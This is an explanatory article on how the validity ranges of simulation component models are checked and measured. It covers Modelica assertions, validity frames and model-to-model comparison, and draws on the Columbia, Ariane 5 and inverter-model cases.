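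In a simulation of an open kettle with a 2-kilowatt heater and 1 kilogram of water starting at 100 °C, the water reaches 110 °C after 21 seconds and 130 °C after 63 seconds, when the assertion fails. Real water would stay at 100 °C, and about 56 grams of it would evaporate in those 63 seconds, producing more than 90 litres of steam. If a safety valve is needed to release that steam, an engineer can't tell from the simulation, because the model doesn't include steam.

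The upper limit of 130 °C is still reasonable for many users. Water in a pressurised heating system can stay liquid at that temperature if the pressure is above about 2.7 bar.

The International Building Performance Simulation Association (IBPSA) library takes a different approach. According to OpenModelica's documentation of one IBPSA water model, the user enters a nominal temperature and pressure, from which the model derives its constant properties. The maximum temperature is the boiling point at the nominal pressure, so with 1 atmosphere the kettle simulation would stop as soon as the water rose above 100 °C.

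That limit is better, but it depends on the nominal pressure and not on the pressure during the simulation. Suppose the user enters 5 bar, so that the limit is about 152 °C, and a leak then lowers the pressure to 1 atmosphere. Water at 110 °C would still pass. To catch this case, the assertion would have to compare the current pressure with the boiling pressure at the current temperature:

```
assert(p > p_boil(T), "Water may boil");
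```

This requires an extra formula for `p_boil`, though a rough one would do. It would also catch boiling at low pressure, for example at a pump inlet.

Even with the right limits on temperature and pressure, one assertion cannot serve every property of interest. These are approximate values for liquid water at 100 °C, under just enough pressure to prevent boiling:

| Property | Model | Real water | Error of the model |
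|---|---|---|---|
| Heat capacity, J/(kg K) | 4,184 | 4,216 | 1% too low |
| Density, kg/m³ | 995.6 | 958 | 4% too high |
| Viscosity, mPa·s | 1.0 | 0.28 | About 3.5 times too high |

A user with a tolerance of 5% can rely on the heat capacity and the density at this temperature but not on the viscosity. The assertion passes whichever property the user needs. In terms of the earlier formula for the validity range, its condition restricts the context c but doesn't include the property P or the tolerance ε.

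For some uses, the model is wrong at every temperature. In certain solar heaters, water circulates without a pump because hot water is less dense than cold. The density of real water falls by about 2.6% between 20 and 80 °C, which is enough to drive the flow. The model keeps density constant, so the simulated water doesn't circulate, even at temperatures well inside the permitted range.

### A resistor, a lookup table and a cold tank

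The library's Resistor has one assertion. Casella, in *Inconsistent behaviour of asserts when using the NF*, reproduces its condition from a simulated circuit:

```
1 + alpha * (T - T_ref) >= 1e-15
```

The left side is the factor by which temperature changes the resistance, and the condition only prevents this factor from becoming zero or negative. JuliaHub's *Analog.Basic.VariableResistor*, a counterpart of the library's variable resistor in another modelling language, contains the same condition, with a message that the temperature is outside the scope of the model. That message sounds like a limit on the resistor's operating temperature.

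If alpha is positive, the factor reaches zero at T_ref − 1/alpha. With the default reference temperature of 300.15 kelvins, the condition fails in these cases:

| alpha, per degree | The assertion fails |
|---|---|
| 0.004 | Below about 50 K (−223 °C) |
| 0.001 | Never, because the threshold is below absolute zero |
| 0 (default) | Never |
| −0.004 | Above about 550 K (277 °C) |

The assertion sets no upper limit on temperature when alpha is positive. At 1,000 °C and an alpha of 0.004, the factor is about 4.9 and the assertion passes, although an ordinary resistor would be destroyed well below that temperature. The condition also does not include R, so a resistor mistakenly given a negative resistance passes too.

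When the heat port is off, as it is by default, T never changes, so the assertion tests the same number throughout the run. It can detect a bad parameter but not an overheated component.

Casella reported a false alarm in OpenModelica, which flagged a violation after 0.00025 seconds in a circuit where alpha was zero. When alpha is zero, the left side of the condition is exactly 1, so the condition cannot be false. The developers fixed the fault, but it shows that coding errors can affect the checks as well as the equations.

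Users have to turn on range checks for lookup tables themselves. An engineer who has measurements but no formula can enter them in a table block such as the library's CombiTable1Ds, which interpolates between the points. By default, if the input lies outside the measured range, the block extends the line through the last two points, and the option to print a warning is off.

If the table gives a battery's usable capacity as 80% at 0 °C and 100% at 20 °C, the block by default extrapolates linearly and returns 120% at 40 °C without a message. The user can turn the warning on, hold the last measured value, or choose a setting that raises an error outside the table. Holding the last value would give a more plausible 100%, but there would still be no message unless the warning was on. The block can check whether an input is outside the data because the first and last entries of the table are the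 limits. But it has no estimate of how far beyond them a straight line remains acceptable.

An assertion can also be too strict. In *Improving assert messages* (Modelica Standard Library issue 4399), Hans Olsson (2024) changed the initial temperature of one tank in a library example to 272.151 kelvins, a thousandth of a degree above the water model's lower limit. The temperature drifts down by about 2.5 thousandths of a degree during the first 100 seconds, and the assertion fails. A shorter step does not prevent the failure, because the temperature in the model actually falls below the limit.

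No property of water changes noticeably over 2.5 thousandths of a degree, and the limit is a rounded figure one degree below the normal freezing point. A warning would suit such an approximate limit better. The message can also confuse the user, because Modelica prints numbers with six significant digits by default. A temperature just below the limit would appear as 272.15, next to a permitted range that starts at 272.15. The specification recommends a short fixed message and leaves it to the tool to add the values, but the tool could round them the same way.

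### Which assumptions can an assertion express?

Of the four kinds of assumption in library components, assertions are best suited to bounded variables. The Resistor already calculates its lost power, so a power rating would take one new parameter and one line of code:

```
assert(LossPower <= P_max, "Power rating exceeded", AssertionLevel.warning);
```

The boiling condition for water is the same kind of check, even though its limit changes with temperature. Choosing the limit is harder than writing the assertion, because a library author does not know how much error the user can tolerate and often has no measurements near the edge of the range.

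A model usually has no variable to test for an effect it neglects, but its author can sometimes estimate the size of the effect from other quantities. A heat capacitor could warn when the Biot number exceeds 0.1, but the user would have to supply the data to calculate that number, whereas the component now needs only a heat capacity. A resistor could compare the current through its stray capacitance, C · dv/dt, with the current from Ohm's law, if the user supplied C. Both checks require some of the data that the simplification was supposed to make unnecessary. The author can make the check optional to spare users this work, but many will then leave it off.

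An assertion can test the value of a default parameter but not whether the user chose it. An alpha of zero, for example, may be an oversight or a deliberate simplification. Modelica offers a better mechanism, which is to give a parameter only a start value instead of a full default. The software may then use that value, but the specification recommends that it notify the user, so people can try out a model quickly and still find the parameters they ought to set. OpenModelica lists a default for the Resistor's alpha but not for its R, so a tool that follows this recommendation can point out a forgotten resistance but not a forgotten temperature coefficient.

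An assertion in a component mostly cannot check conditions on the component's surroundings. It can use the component's own variables, including the values at its connectors, so it can test whether the pressure at a pipe's inlet is high enough. Some vessel models in libraries also count the connections at each port and raise an error if there is more than one. But an assertion inside a resistor cannot detect a hot transformer next to it on the circuit board unless somebody has modelled the heat that passes between them. It also cannot check whether the source that supplies the resistor's voltage is accurate at the frequency in question. Checking such conditions requires information from both sides of a connection, which contracts between components provide.

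## How is a component's validity range measured?

An assertion needs a limit, and library authors often have no measurements to derive one from. To find where a component model stops being accurate enough, engineers have to compare it with the real part in a range of contexts. They can then record the comparisons and their results in a validity frame.

### What a validity frame contains

Van Mierlo and colleagues divide a validity frame into five parts. For a resistor model based on Ohm's law, they look like this:

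| Part of the frame | Content for the resistor |
|---|---|
| Properties of interest | The relation between voltage and current |
| Influencing factors | Ambient temperature, and the frequency and amplitude of the voltage |
| Experiments | The circuit, the voltages applied, the temperature, the solver settings |
| Validation procedure | How to compare measured and simulated currents, and with what tolerance |
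| Validity conditions | For example, 0 to 48.1 volts at 50 °C |

An influencing factor is a property of the environment that the model does not control but that can change its behaviour or validity range. Someone choosing a component from a library mainly needs the validity conditions. The other four parts are the evidence for those conditions and should be detailed enough for another engineer to repeat the experiments.

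The validity frame grew out of Zeigler's experimental frame, which specifies the conditions of an experiment. Denil, Klikovits and colleagues (2017), in *The experiment model and validity frame in M&S*, added the information an engineer needs to reproduce a real experiment in simulation. Engineers can use the validity frame to test a model against the real system or to calibrate it, which means adjusting its parameters until it is valid.

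*Validity Frame Concept as Effort-Cutting Technique within the Verification and Validation* (Van Acker, Oakes and colleagues, 2020) turned the frame into a machine-readable data package. Its example is an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The package describes the model's inputs and outputs, such as a distance signal between 0 and 100 metres, and its measured accuracy, for example a root mean square error of 0.55 in the velocity. It also records the solver, step size, processor and compiler options, because the same equations can give different results on a desktop computer and a small processor in a car.

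The package also groups inputs for which the model behaves similarly. For one safety function, the groups are distances of 0 to 25 metres and 26 to 100 metres. As printed, a distance of 25.5 metres belongs to neither group, so a program that picked test cases from these groups would never test it. Van Acker and colleagues warn that faulty or incomplete frame data leads to nonsensical or failed tests.

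*Real-Time Adaptive Abstraction and Approximation Using Validity Frames* (Biglari and Denil, 2023) gives a later formal definition from the same research community. It adds an explicit mapping from each property and influencing factor to the part of the model that represents it. For a constant-resistance model, the entry for temperature would be empty.

Mittal and colleagues considered the existing definitions too ad hoc and wrote an ontology, a formal vocabulary of concepts and the relations between them. Their software stores each comparison with the model, the distance function, the distance Δ and the tolerance ε. Storing Δ lets projects with different tolerances use the same measurement without repeating it. If an experiment gave a difference of 0.3 ohms, the model is valid under that experiment's conditions for a user who accepts 0.5 ohms but not for one who accepts only 0.1.

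Research groups still use different terms for the validity range. Braun, Steimle and colleagues (2024) call it a "validity domain" in *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups*, while Mittal and colleagues call it a "validity frame".

### From single comparisons to a range

The workflow of Mittal and colleagues compares model and reality one context at a time:

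```
for each context c that the user asks about:
    if stored results already settle c, use them
    otherwise:
        run the real experiment in c    ->  P_system(c)
        run the simulation in c         ->  P_model(c)
        compute Δ( P_system(c), P_model(c) )
        label c valid if Δ ≤ ε, and invalid if not
        store c, Δ, ε and the label
infer a range from all the labelled contexts
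```

Everything before the last line produces facts about particular experiments. The last line goes beyond them, and the ontology has separate terms for what engineers have observed and what they infer:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Abstract validity frame | Every context in which the model is valid, tested or not |
| Concrete validity frame | The tested contexts in which the model proved valid |
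| Concrete invalidity frame | The tested contexts in which the model proved invalid |
| Inferred validity frame | The range that engineers estimate from the tests and their knowledge of the subject |

The abstract frame is the set V from the formula at the start. It may be infinite, so nobody can establish it by testing. In practice, users rely on the inferred frame. Mittal and colleagues describe the inferred frame as an assumption that all later uses of the model share.

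According to the same paper, earlier work had no notion of an invalidity frame. Without one, a context missing from the valid list may be one where the model failed or one that nobody has tried. A user who needs that context would reject the model if it had failed there, but would run a test if nobody had tried it.

### Two measurements of a resistor

Van Mierlo and colleagues connected a single resistor to a direct-current source and kept the surroundings at 50 °C. They measured the current at different voltages, then simulated the same experiment from 0 to 100 volts. The measured currents follow the straight line of Ohm's law at first, but above 48.1 volts they deviate from it by more than the tolerance.

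The paper has two tolerances, 0.1 and 0.001 amperes. Only the 0.001-ampere tolerance, about 0.5% of the current at 48.1 volts, is within this limit.

The paper also records how quickly the error grows beyond the limit. If it grows slowly, users may decide that the range has some "stretch", depending on whether the application is safety-critical. The heat in the resistor rises with the square of the voltage, so if the resistance rises in proportion to the heat, the error in the current grows with the cube of the voltage. By this rough calculation, exceeding the limit by 10% increases the error by a third, and running at twice the limit multiplies it by eight, to about 0.008 amperes.

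The limit of 48.1 volts applies only at 50 °C. When the team repeated the experiment at other ambient temperatures, the maximum voltage changed. With alternating voltage, it fell steeply as the frequency rose towards 10 megahertz. A frame for this model therefore has to contain curves, because a single limit would not hold under other conditions.

Mittal and colleagues focused on temperature. They applied a direct voltage, measured the current, and observed the resistor's temperature with a precision infrared camera. They calculated resistance, the property of interest, as voltage divided by current and compared it with two models at five temperatures. They used a tolerance of 0.1 ohms, which they call naive and chose only to demonstrate the workflow.

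| Model | Valid tests | Invalid tests | Inferred range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant resistance | 4 | 1, at 180 °C | 31 to 144 °C |
| Resistance with a temperature term | 5 | 0 | 31 to 180 °C |

Their inference rule counts everything between two valid tests as valid. The upper limits of the two ranges have different meanings. The constant model passed at 144 °C and failed at 180 °C, so it probably becomes inaccurate somewhere between those temperatures. The other model passed at 180 °C, the hottest test, and may be valid well above it. Both ranges start at 31 °C only because that was the lowest temperature tested. This frame therefore doesn't support using the constant model at 20 °C, although the model is probably accurate there.

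An engineer could narrow the uncertain gap between 144 and 180 °C by testing at 162 °C, seeing which half contains the limit, and then testing the middle of that half. Five such tests would locate the limit to within about 1 degree.

Combining the two studies would be risky because they don't use "temperature" consistently. In the first, 50 °C is the temperature of the surroundings. At 48.1 volts, the resistor turns more than 9 watts into heat, so it must be hotter than its surroundings. The camera in the second study measured the resistor itself, but the paper also describes 180 °C as the temperature of the operating environment. A user who read 144 °C as an air temperature could overheat the resistor while seeming to stay within the validity range.

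A frame measured on one resistor may not hold for another of the same type. Manufacturers commonly sell resistors with a tolerance of 1%, so a part labelled 100 ohms may have anything from 99 to 101. A deviation of 1 ohm is ten times the 0.1 ohms in the second study. The frame can hold for both resistors only if someone calibrates the model to each of them, or if the frame's own tolerance is wide enough to cover the difference.

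### Between the tested points

A model that passes tests at two points can safely be assumed valid between them only if its error does not rise and fall again in that interval. The error can do this for some alloys, such as manganin, whose resistance increases slightly with temperature, peaks and then decreases. Suppose a resistor of this kind has a resistance of 100 ohms at 0 °C and 100 °C, and 100.125 ohms at 50 °C. A model that assumes a constant 100 ohms has no error in tests at 0 °C and 100 °C, but with a tolerance of 0.1 ohms it is invalid at 50 °C, where its error is 0.125 ohms.

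More tests would reveal the peak, but some contexts would always remain untested. Biglari, Denil and Gomes therefore prefer a graded measure to a yes-or-no answer. In *Validity Frames for Self-Adaptive Systems*, they describe a validity frame as a software component that takes the conditions of a planned simulation and returns a degree of trust. The simplest version calculates how close those conditions are to those of past validation experiments.

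Their example is a car suspension, simulated at speeds from 10 to 70 metres per second and with spring stiffnesses from 6,000 to 35,000 newtons per metre. For two experiments with speeds v₁ and v₂ and stiffnesses k₁ and k₂, a distance could take this form:

```
d = √( ((v₁ − v₂) / s_v)² + ((k₁ − k₂) / s_k)² )
```

The scales s_v and s_k are necessary because speed and stiffness have different units. With both scales set to 1, a change in stiffness from 12,000 to 12,100, which hardly matters, would give a distance of 100, while a change in speed from 10 to 70 metres per second would give only 60. Choosing the scales means judging how strongly each factor affects the model's accuracy, which the experiments were partly meant to determine.

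An alternative is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it. It usually reconstructs inputs well if they resemble its training data, so a large reconstruction error indicates unfamiliar conditions. This check can also run while the real system operates, if it is fast enough.

The evidence for the graded measure is thin so far. Biglari and colleagues state that they did not carry out the laboratory tests their suspension frame would depend on. For the distance measure, they cite an earlier paper, *Towards a Validity Frame of Multi-Modal Surrogate Models for Traffic Simulation* (Biglari, Gomes and Denil, 2025), which used distance for a different purpose. That study trained neural networks to replace a slow traffic simulation of Wilrijk, a district of Antwerp. One network learned from light traffic and one from heavy traffic, and each predicted the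 average waiting time. The researchers calculated the distances between training examples to discard near-duplicates, and removed 8,046 of the 8,999 examples of heavy traffic.

When the networks were then tested on traffic twice as dense as the heavy setting, their predictions were wrong. This result fits the idea that predictions deserve less trust in unfamiliar conditions. But the comparison covers only two cases, inside and outside the training range, so it does not establish that errors grow steadily with distance from that range.

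A model that is valid under the conditions of a past experiment may not be valid under similar conditions. At atmospheric pressure, water at 99 °C and water at 101 °C are close by any ordinary measure of distance, but a model of liquid water is valid only at 99 °C. Distance to past experiments is informative where the real system changes smoothly, but misleading near a sudden change. The distance measure should also account for failures. If the model proved invalid in the nearest past experiment, a short distance is a reason to trust it less.

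### Does the model lead to the same decision?

All the methods so far require a numerical tolerance, and users often do not know how much error they can accept. Biglari and Denil (2025), in *Decision Oriented Technique (DOTechnique)*, avoid the question for models that support a decision. They call a simple model valid wherever it leads to the same decision as a more detailed one. If m_s is the simple model, m_h the detailed model, D the rule that turns a prediction into a decision, and F the set of contexts worth considering, the validity range is:

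```
V = { x in F : D( m_h(x) ) = D( m_s(x) ) }
```

For decisions that are numbers, such as a braking force, they require a difference smaller than a tolerance instead.

For example, a car might change lanes if the gap to the car ahead is predicted to fall below 40 metres. If the detailed model predicts 60 metres and the simple one 50, the car stays in its lane either way, so the 10-metre difference doesn't affect the decision. If the predictions are 41 and 39 metres, the decisions differ even though the models almost agree. The new criterion is therefore more lenient than a fixed tolerance in some contexts and stricter in others.

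The technique searches for the edge of the validity range by bisection. It starts with one context where the decisions agree and one where they differ, tests the midpoint, and then uses the midpoint to replace whichever end gave the same result. It repeats this until the two ends are close enough together. The same procedure would narrow the gap between 144 and 180 °C for the resistor.

Biglari and Denil tried it on a simulated three-lane highway with six cars around the car that makes the decision. In the detailed model, every car has its own controller and reacts to the others. The simple model assumes that each car keeps its current acceleration a:

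```
x(t) = ½ a t² + v t + x₀
```

For each surrounding car, the algorithm first finds the position at which the simple and detailed models begin to lead to the same decision about changing lanes. It divides the valid positions into steps and searches for the limiting speed at each step. Then it does the same for acceleration at each valid combination of position and speed. Constraints such as a minimum speed of 6 metres per second and gaps of at least 30 metres in front and behind reduce the search. The resulting plot shows the region of positions, speeds and accelerations in which the simple model can replace the detailed one.

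Part of that region is assumed rather than tested. Once the algorithm has found a limiting position, it counts every position further away as valid, and it treats higher relative speeds and accelerations in a similar way. This is plausible for a car ahead that is pulling away, but less obvious for a car that is catching up from behind. The search also handles one surrounding car at a time, so it does not cover situations where two cars are both near their limits.

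The search routine in the printed algorithm also treats the upper end of each interval as the valid one. For cars behind, the valid positions are at the lower end, so the routine would miss the boundary. A shorter version in the same paper works in both directions, so this may be only an error in the listing.

A range of this kind also depends on the decision rule as much as on the model. If an engineer changes the lane-changing threshold from 40 to 50 metres, the contexts where the two models disagree change too, and someone has to repeat the search. That is acceptable for a model built into one product, but awkward for a library component whose author does not know what decisions users will make with it.

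### The number of experiments

Testing a component at five temperatures takes five experiments. Testing every combination of five temperatures, five voltages and five frequencies takes 125, and with six factors the number rises to 15,625. At one hour each, those experiments would take almost two years of continuous work. Braun and colleagues, who want to assemble simulations of automated cars from components with known validity domains, acknowledge that covering so many dimensions takes a lot of effort.

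Halving helps most with a single factor, where it can locate a limit within a 200-metre range to the nearest metre in 8 tests. If the highway search used 20 steps each for position and speed, and about 7 tests to find each limiting speed or acceleration, it would need roughly 3,000 comparisons for each surrounding car. Another factor divided into 20 steps would raise that to about 60,000. Biglari and Denil accept that their simple search does not scale well to many dimensions, and they leave better algorithms to other work. They also note that they cannot generalise from one case study.

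One way to measure a validity range is to use each test to deduce the results for a whole region of untested cases. In an example from Biglari and Denil, a machine weighing 15,220 kilograms cannot brake safely on a slope of 19 degrees. A heavier machine, or the same machine on a steeper slope, would also fail, so nobody needs to test those cases. Similarly, if a machine weighing 22,330 kilograms brakes safely at 6 degrees, lighter machines will do so on gentler slopes.

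*Reasonable Experiments in Model-Based Systems Engineering* (Cederbladh, Cleophas and colleagues, 2025) presents a general framework built on this principle. The framework stores earlier questions, experiments and answers, and tries to derive a new answer from them before it requests another experiment. For example, if a train stops within a certain distance from one speed, it will also do so from a lower speed. The framework can also reuse recorded data for a different property, such as energy consumption, and it accepts close matches. If a train did not stop within 400 metres, an engineer early in a project may take that as the answer for 401 metres too. Cederbladh and colleagues report that they could reuse a substantial number of experiments in a case study on batteries for earth-moving machines.

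These deductions are only as reliable as the physics behind them. The formula for stopping distance in the train example omits a division by the train's mass when it converts force into acceleration, so it implies that a heavier train on a level track with friction stops sooner. With a fixed braking force, a heavier train needs a longer distance, which agrees with the example of the machine on a slope. A program that used the printed formula could infer from a test with a light train that a heavy one would stop in time. The mistake does not affect the paper's own deductions about speed, but it shows that a rule for reusing experiments is itself a model and needs validation. Cederbladh and colleagues also assume that somebody has validated the models before reuse begins, so their framework saves repeated work but does not replace the first round of measurements.

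Van Acker and colleagues accept that validity frames take more effort during development but argue that the benefit grows with every reuse. This argument is stronger for a library resistor that thousands of engineers will use than for a special pump built for one plant.

### Comparing a model with another model

Real experiments can be so expensive that engineers compare a simple model with a more detailed one instead. Van Mierlo and colleagues explicitly allow this if the detailed model has a wider validity range. The highway and traffic studies both used this approach. In the traffic study, the reference was a simulator with randomly generated trips, because the researchers had no real data.

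The errors of the two comparisons can then add up. If Δ is an ordinary distance, such as the difference between two currents, this inequality holds:

```
Δ(system, simple)  ≤  Δ(system, detailed) + Δ(detailed, simple)
```

Suppose a detailed resistor model is accurate to within 0.0008 amperes and the Ohm's law model agrees with it to within 0.001 amperes. The Ohm's law model may then be wrong by up to 0.0018 amperes, so a user with a tolerance of 0.001 amperes cannot rely on it. The detailed model's accuracy can only be found by measuring the real system.

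Comparing decisions provides no such bound. If the detailed model recommends a dangerous lane change and the simple model agrees, the technique counts the simple model as valid. Biglari and Denil limit this risk by using the detailed model only within its validated range. The last test in the traffic study, however, used very dense traffic outside the validity range of its reference simulator, so even an exact match with the simulator would not have shown that the neural networks were valid there.

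### Factors that nobody varied

A validity frame can show the effect of a factor such as temperature only if someone has thought of varying it. Biglari and Denil describe a case from their own research on lane changes. They had compared two simple models of the surrounding traffic that both assumed other cars stay in their lanes. They later added one influencing factor, whether the car ahead has its turn signal on, and a more detailed model that simulates the other cars' lane changes. The controlled car decided to change lanes when the signal was off but stayed in its lane when the signal was on. Comparing the first two models could not have revealed this, because both assumed that the car ahead would stay in its lane.

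The same paper acknowledges that nobody can list all the properties of a real object in all its possible contexts. In the falling-ball contest of Spiegel and colleagues, even the winner missed several assumptions of a very simple model. For the two resistor studies, factors that might matter include humidity, air flow and the part's age. Moving air cools a resistor, so a limit of 48.1 volts measured in still air could be lower than necessary next to a fan. If the limit were measured next to a fan, it could be too high for a resistor in a closed box.

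More thorough records are a partial remedy. *A Framework for Managing Conceptual Traceability in Simulation Experiments*, by Mittal, Vangheluwe and Blouin, extends the earlier ontology so that engineers can also record why they performed an experiment, how they designed it and how the instruments may have disturbed it. For example, an ammeter with a resistance of 0.1 ohms could cause an error as large as the entire tolerance in the second resistor study if the voltage were measured across both the ammeter and the resistor. The researchers have tried their software on a Modelica model of a notch filter, which blocks a narrow band of frequencies. They list scalability and ease of use for non-experts among the open questions.

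An engineer who suspects that air flow matters can use such a record to check whether anyone controlled it and to repeat the experiment with a fan, but one who hasn't thought of air flow would still see only a voltage range and a temperature.

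## What has gone wrong when models were reused outside their range?

Accidents rarely have a single cause, so it is hard to tell how much damage a misused model caused. A laboratory experiment by Van Mierlo and colleagues is easier to interpret because they designed a circuit from library models, then built and measured it.

### A filter designed by software

The circuit was a high-pass filter, which lets through alternating voltages above a cutoff frequency and weakens those below it. Engineers express the weakening in decibels:

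```
attenuation = 20 * log10( V_out / V_in )
```

The filter had to work from 0 hertz to 1 megahertz, at 0.1 to 100 volts and at 20 to 50 °C. It had to pass about 71% of the voltage (−3 decibels) at about 460 hertz and pass the voltage unchanged (0 decibels) above the cutoff.

An automated search assembled the circuit from ideal models of a resistor, a capacitor and an inductor. It had to use exactly one of each and connect them legally. In simulation, the design met the requirements almost perfectly. When the team built it on a breadboard, the measured curve differed significantly from the simulated one.

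The operating conditions were outside the resistor model's validity range. The model's limit of 48.1 volts at 50 °C corresponds to about 0.19 amperes, while a 100-volt source can drive about 0.4 amperes through the same resistor. Van Mierlo and colleagues judged that the required frequencies also exceeded the range. The search had rules about legal connections but none about these limits, so it could not reject a design for exceeding them.

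The team saw that it could either keep the simple models within their ranges during the search, which might take more components, or use more detailed models. The final design combined both ideas. It was a second-order filter, which suppresses low frequencies more steeply than a first-order one, and it used detailed resistor models. This time, the measurements were close to the simulation.

The experiment doesn't prove that the resistor caused the original mismatch. Van Mierlo and colleagues examined only the resistor's range, although real capacitors, inductors and breadboards also have stray effects, and components can disturb each other. The redesign changed both the circuit and the resistor model. A more direct test would be to simulate the first circuit with the detailed resistor model and compare the result with the measurements, but the paper doesn't include this test.

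Heating probably explains little of the mismatch. Even at 100 volts, the current error for a single resistor was about 5%. In a simple filter, a 5% error in resistance changes the output by less than half a decibel, which is hard to see on a plot that spans 70 decibels. Stray capacitance and inductance, in the resistor or elsewhere, seem more likely causes.

### Crater and the loss of Columbia

On 16 January 2003, about 81 seconds into the flight of the space shuttle Columbia, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers had to estimate the damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report (2003), available from NASA, describes how they used a model called Crater, which predicts how deeply debris will penetrate a tile of the heat shield:

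```
p = 0.0195 * (L/d)^0.45 * d * ρ_P^0.27 * (V − V*)^(2/3)
    / ( S_T^(1/4) * ρ_T^(1/6) )
```

Here p is the depth, and L, d and ρ_P are the length, diameter and density of the projectile. V is its impact velocity, and V* is the velocity it needs to break the tile's coating. S_T and ρ_T are the strength and density of the tile, and 0.0195 is an empirical constant.

Engineers wrote the original equation in 1966 to assess damage from micrometeoroids in the Apollo programme, and adapted it to shuttle tiles between 1979 and 1985. They mostly used it on launch days to judge the danger from ice falling off the tank. The tests behind it used small pieces of ice and foam fired at single tiles. Engineers did not test larger pieces because nobody believed debris that large could hit the shuttle.

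The Board compared the limits of the tests and the equation with the values for Columbia:

| Quantity | Validated range | Columbia's foam |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | About 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2.0 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
| Velocity | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 feet per second |

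The foam's shape, density and velocity were within the limits, but its volume was 400 times that of the largest test piece, or 640 times by one of the analysts' early size estimates. The equation still gives an answer for a projectile of this size. For a given shape, density and velocity, it predicts a depth proportional to the diameter. A 6-inch projectile would therefore go three times as deep as a 2-inch one, but nobody had checked whether real tiles behave that way.

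The engineer who ran Crater had reservations about applying it to such a large piece. He had been trained on the program but had used it only twice before, and he did not consult the more experienced engineers in California, whose work Boeing had just transferred to Houston.

Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile, which would have exposed the aluminium airframe to the heat of re-entry. The team assessing the damage discounted this prediction because Crater had overestimated the depth in tests with small projectiles and does not account for a denser, much stronger layer at the bottom of each tile.

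The argument from past tests was the weaker of the two. Engineers called Crater "conservative" because it had erred on the safe side, but only for pieces of up to 3 cubic inches. According to the Board, Crater's precision outside its validated limits is unknown, so for a much larger piece the error could have gone in either direction. The dense layer was a physical reason to expect less damage, but the team had no tests showing how well it would resist foam of this size.

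The team extrapolated again for the wing's leading edge, which is made of reinforced carbon-carbon panels instead of tiles. They used a similar formula, which was originally meant to help designers choose the panels' thickness and had been validated in 1984 with ice cylinders less than an inch thick. The formula predicted that debris would penetrate a panel at impact angles above 15 degrees, and in one scenario the foam hit the leading edge at 21 degrees. The team concluded that foam would not penetrate at angles up to 21 degrees because it is less dense than ice. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this reasoning, but nobody analyzed the panels again.

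More detailed computer codes could handle larger projectiles. But Boeing and NASA had not approved them for this use, because comparing them with test data would take time, whereas Crater gave results quickly.

The engineers also asked for images of the wing in orbit, because the danger depended on exactly where the foam had hit. Managers cancelled the request to the military. The Board pointed out that the engineers needed images to assess the damage properly, but first had to use their assessment to show that they needed the images. The managers never received a full account of the assumptions and uncertainty in the analysis of the panels.

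Columbia broke apart during re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. The Board concluded, in findings that Spaceflight Now reprinted, that the foam had critically damaged the leading edge of the left wing and that NASA's tools, including Crater, were inadequate for evaluating such damage. The leading edge is not made of tiles, so the extrapolation from ice to foam was more directly relevant to the accident than the better-known misuse of Crater. Neither model was solely to blame, because shuttle managers had shared their belief that the strike was harmless before any analysis began.

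### Ariane 5 flight 501

Software can have a validity range too. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up less than a minute into its flight. The inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement and was practically the same as the one on Ariane 4.

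One part of the unit's software aligned its sensors before launch. To check the alignment, it calculated a value called horizontal bias, which depended on the horizontal velocity the sensors detected. The software converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which can only hold whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. Any value outside that range caused an error.

The developers had examined such conversions and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that these were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of horizontal bias on Ariane 4.

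Ariane 5 followed a different trajectory, and its horizontal velocity built up five times as fast. The alignment software also kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, when its results were meaningless. On Ariane 4, this feature let the launch team restart the countdown quickly after a late interruption, and they had used it once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need it, but the project kept it, presumably because engineers were reluctant to change software that had worked well.

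The project partners had agreed to leave the three variables unprotected, but the source code contained no justification for this. The board found that the volume of documentation had effectively hidden the assumption from outside reviewers. The unit's specification stated no restrictions on its use. The partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of that specification, so nobody tested the unit with that trajectory.

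Engineers could also have found the problem in simulations of the complete flight. These simulations used many pieces of real equipment, but software models replaced the two navigation units. Engineers considered the real units fully qualified, and the test facility could not generate precise enough input signals for them. The board accepted the technical arguments but objected to the assumption that separate tests, or earlier flights on Ariane 4, had validated the unit for Ariane 5. The models may have been adequate for testing the rocket's guidance, but they evidently did not reproduce the conversion error and so could not reveal it.

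About 30 seconds after lift-off, the horizontal bias exceeded the limit. The backup unit stopped first, and the active unit, which ran identical software, stopped about 0.05 seconds later. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error because the designers were thinking of random hardware faults, where a backup can take over. The main computer then used diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their extreme positions.

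The software therefore detected the out-of-range value, but its response was disastrous. The flight no longer needed the alignment calculation, so the rocket would probably have continued normally if the software had ignored the error. Anyone who writes a Modelica assertion faces a similar choice between an error and a warning.

After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software in a simulation with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure. The board recommended including trajectory data in specifications and tests. It also asked the project to identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about values that the equipment supplies.

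### Generic inverter models in power grids

Solar plants, batteries and many wind turbines feed the grid through inverters, electronic devices whose software controls how they respond to a disturbance. Grid planners simulate these plants to find out whether they will keep running after a fault, such as a short circuit on a power line.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) oversees the reliability of the continent's power grids. NERC (2025) analysed ten large disturbances since 2016 in which inverter-based plants unexpectedly reduced their output, by nearly 15,000 megawatts in total. It named poor modelling and poor study practices as contributing causes.

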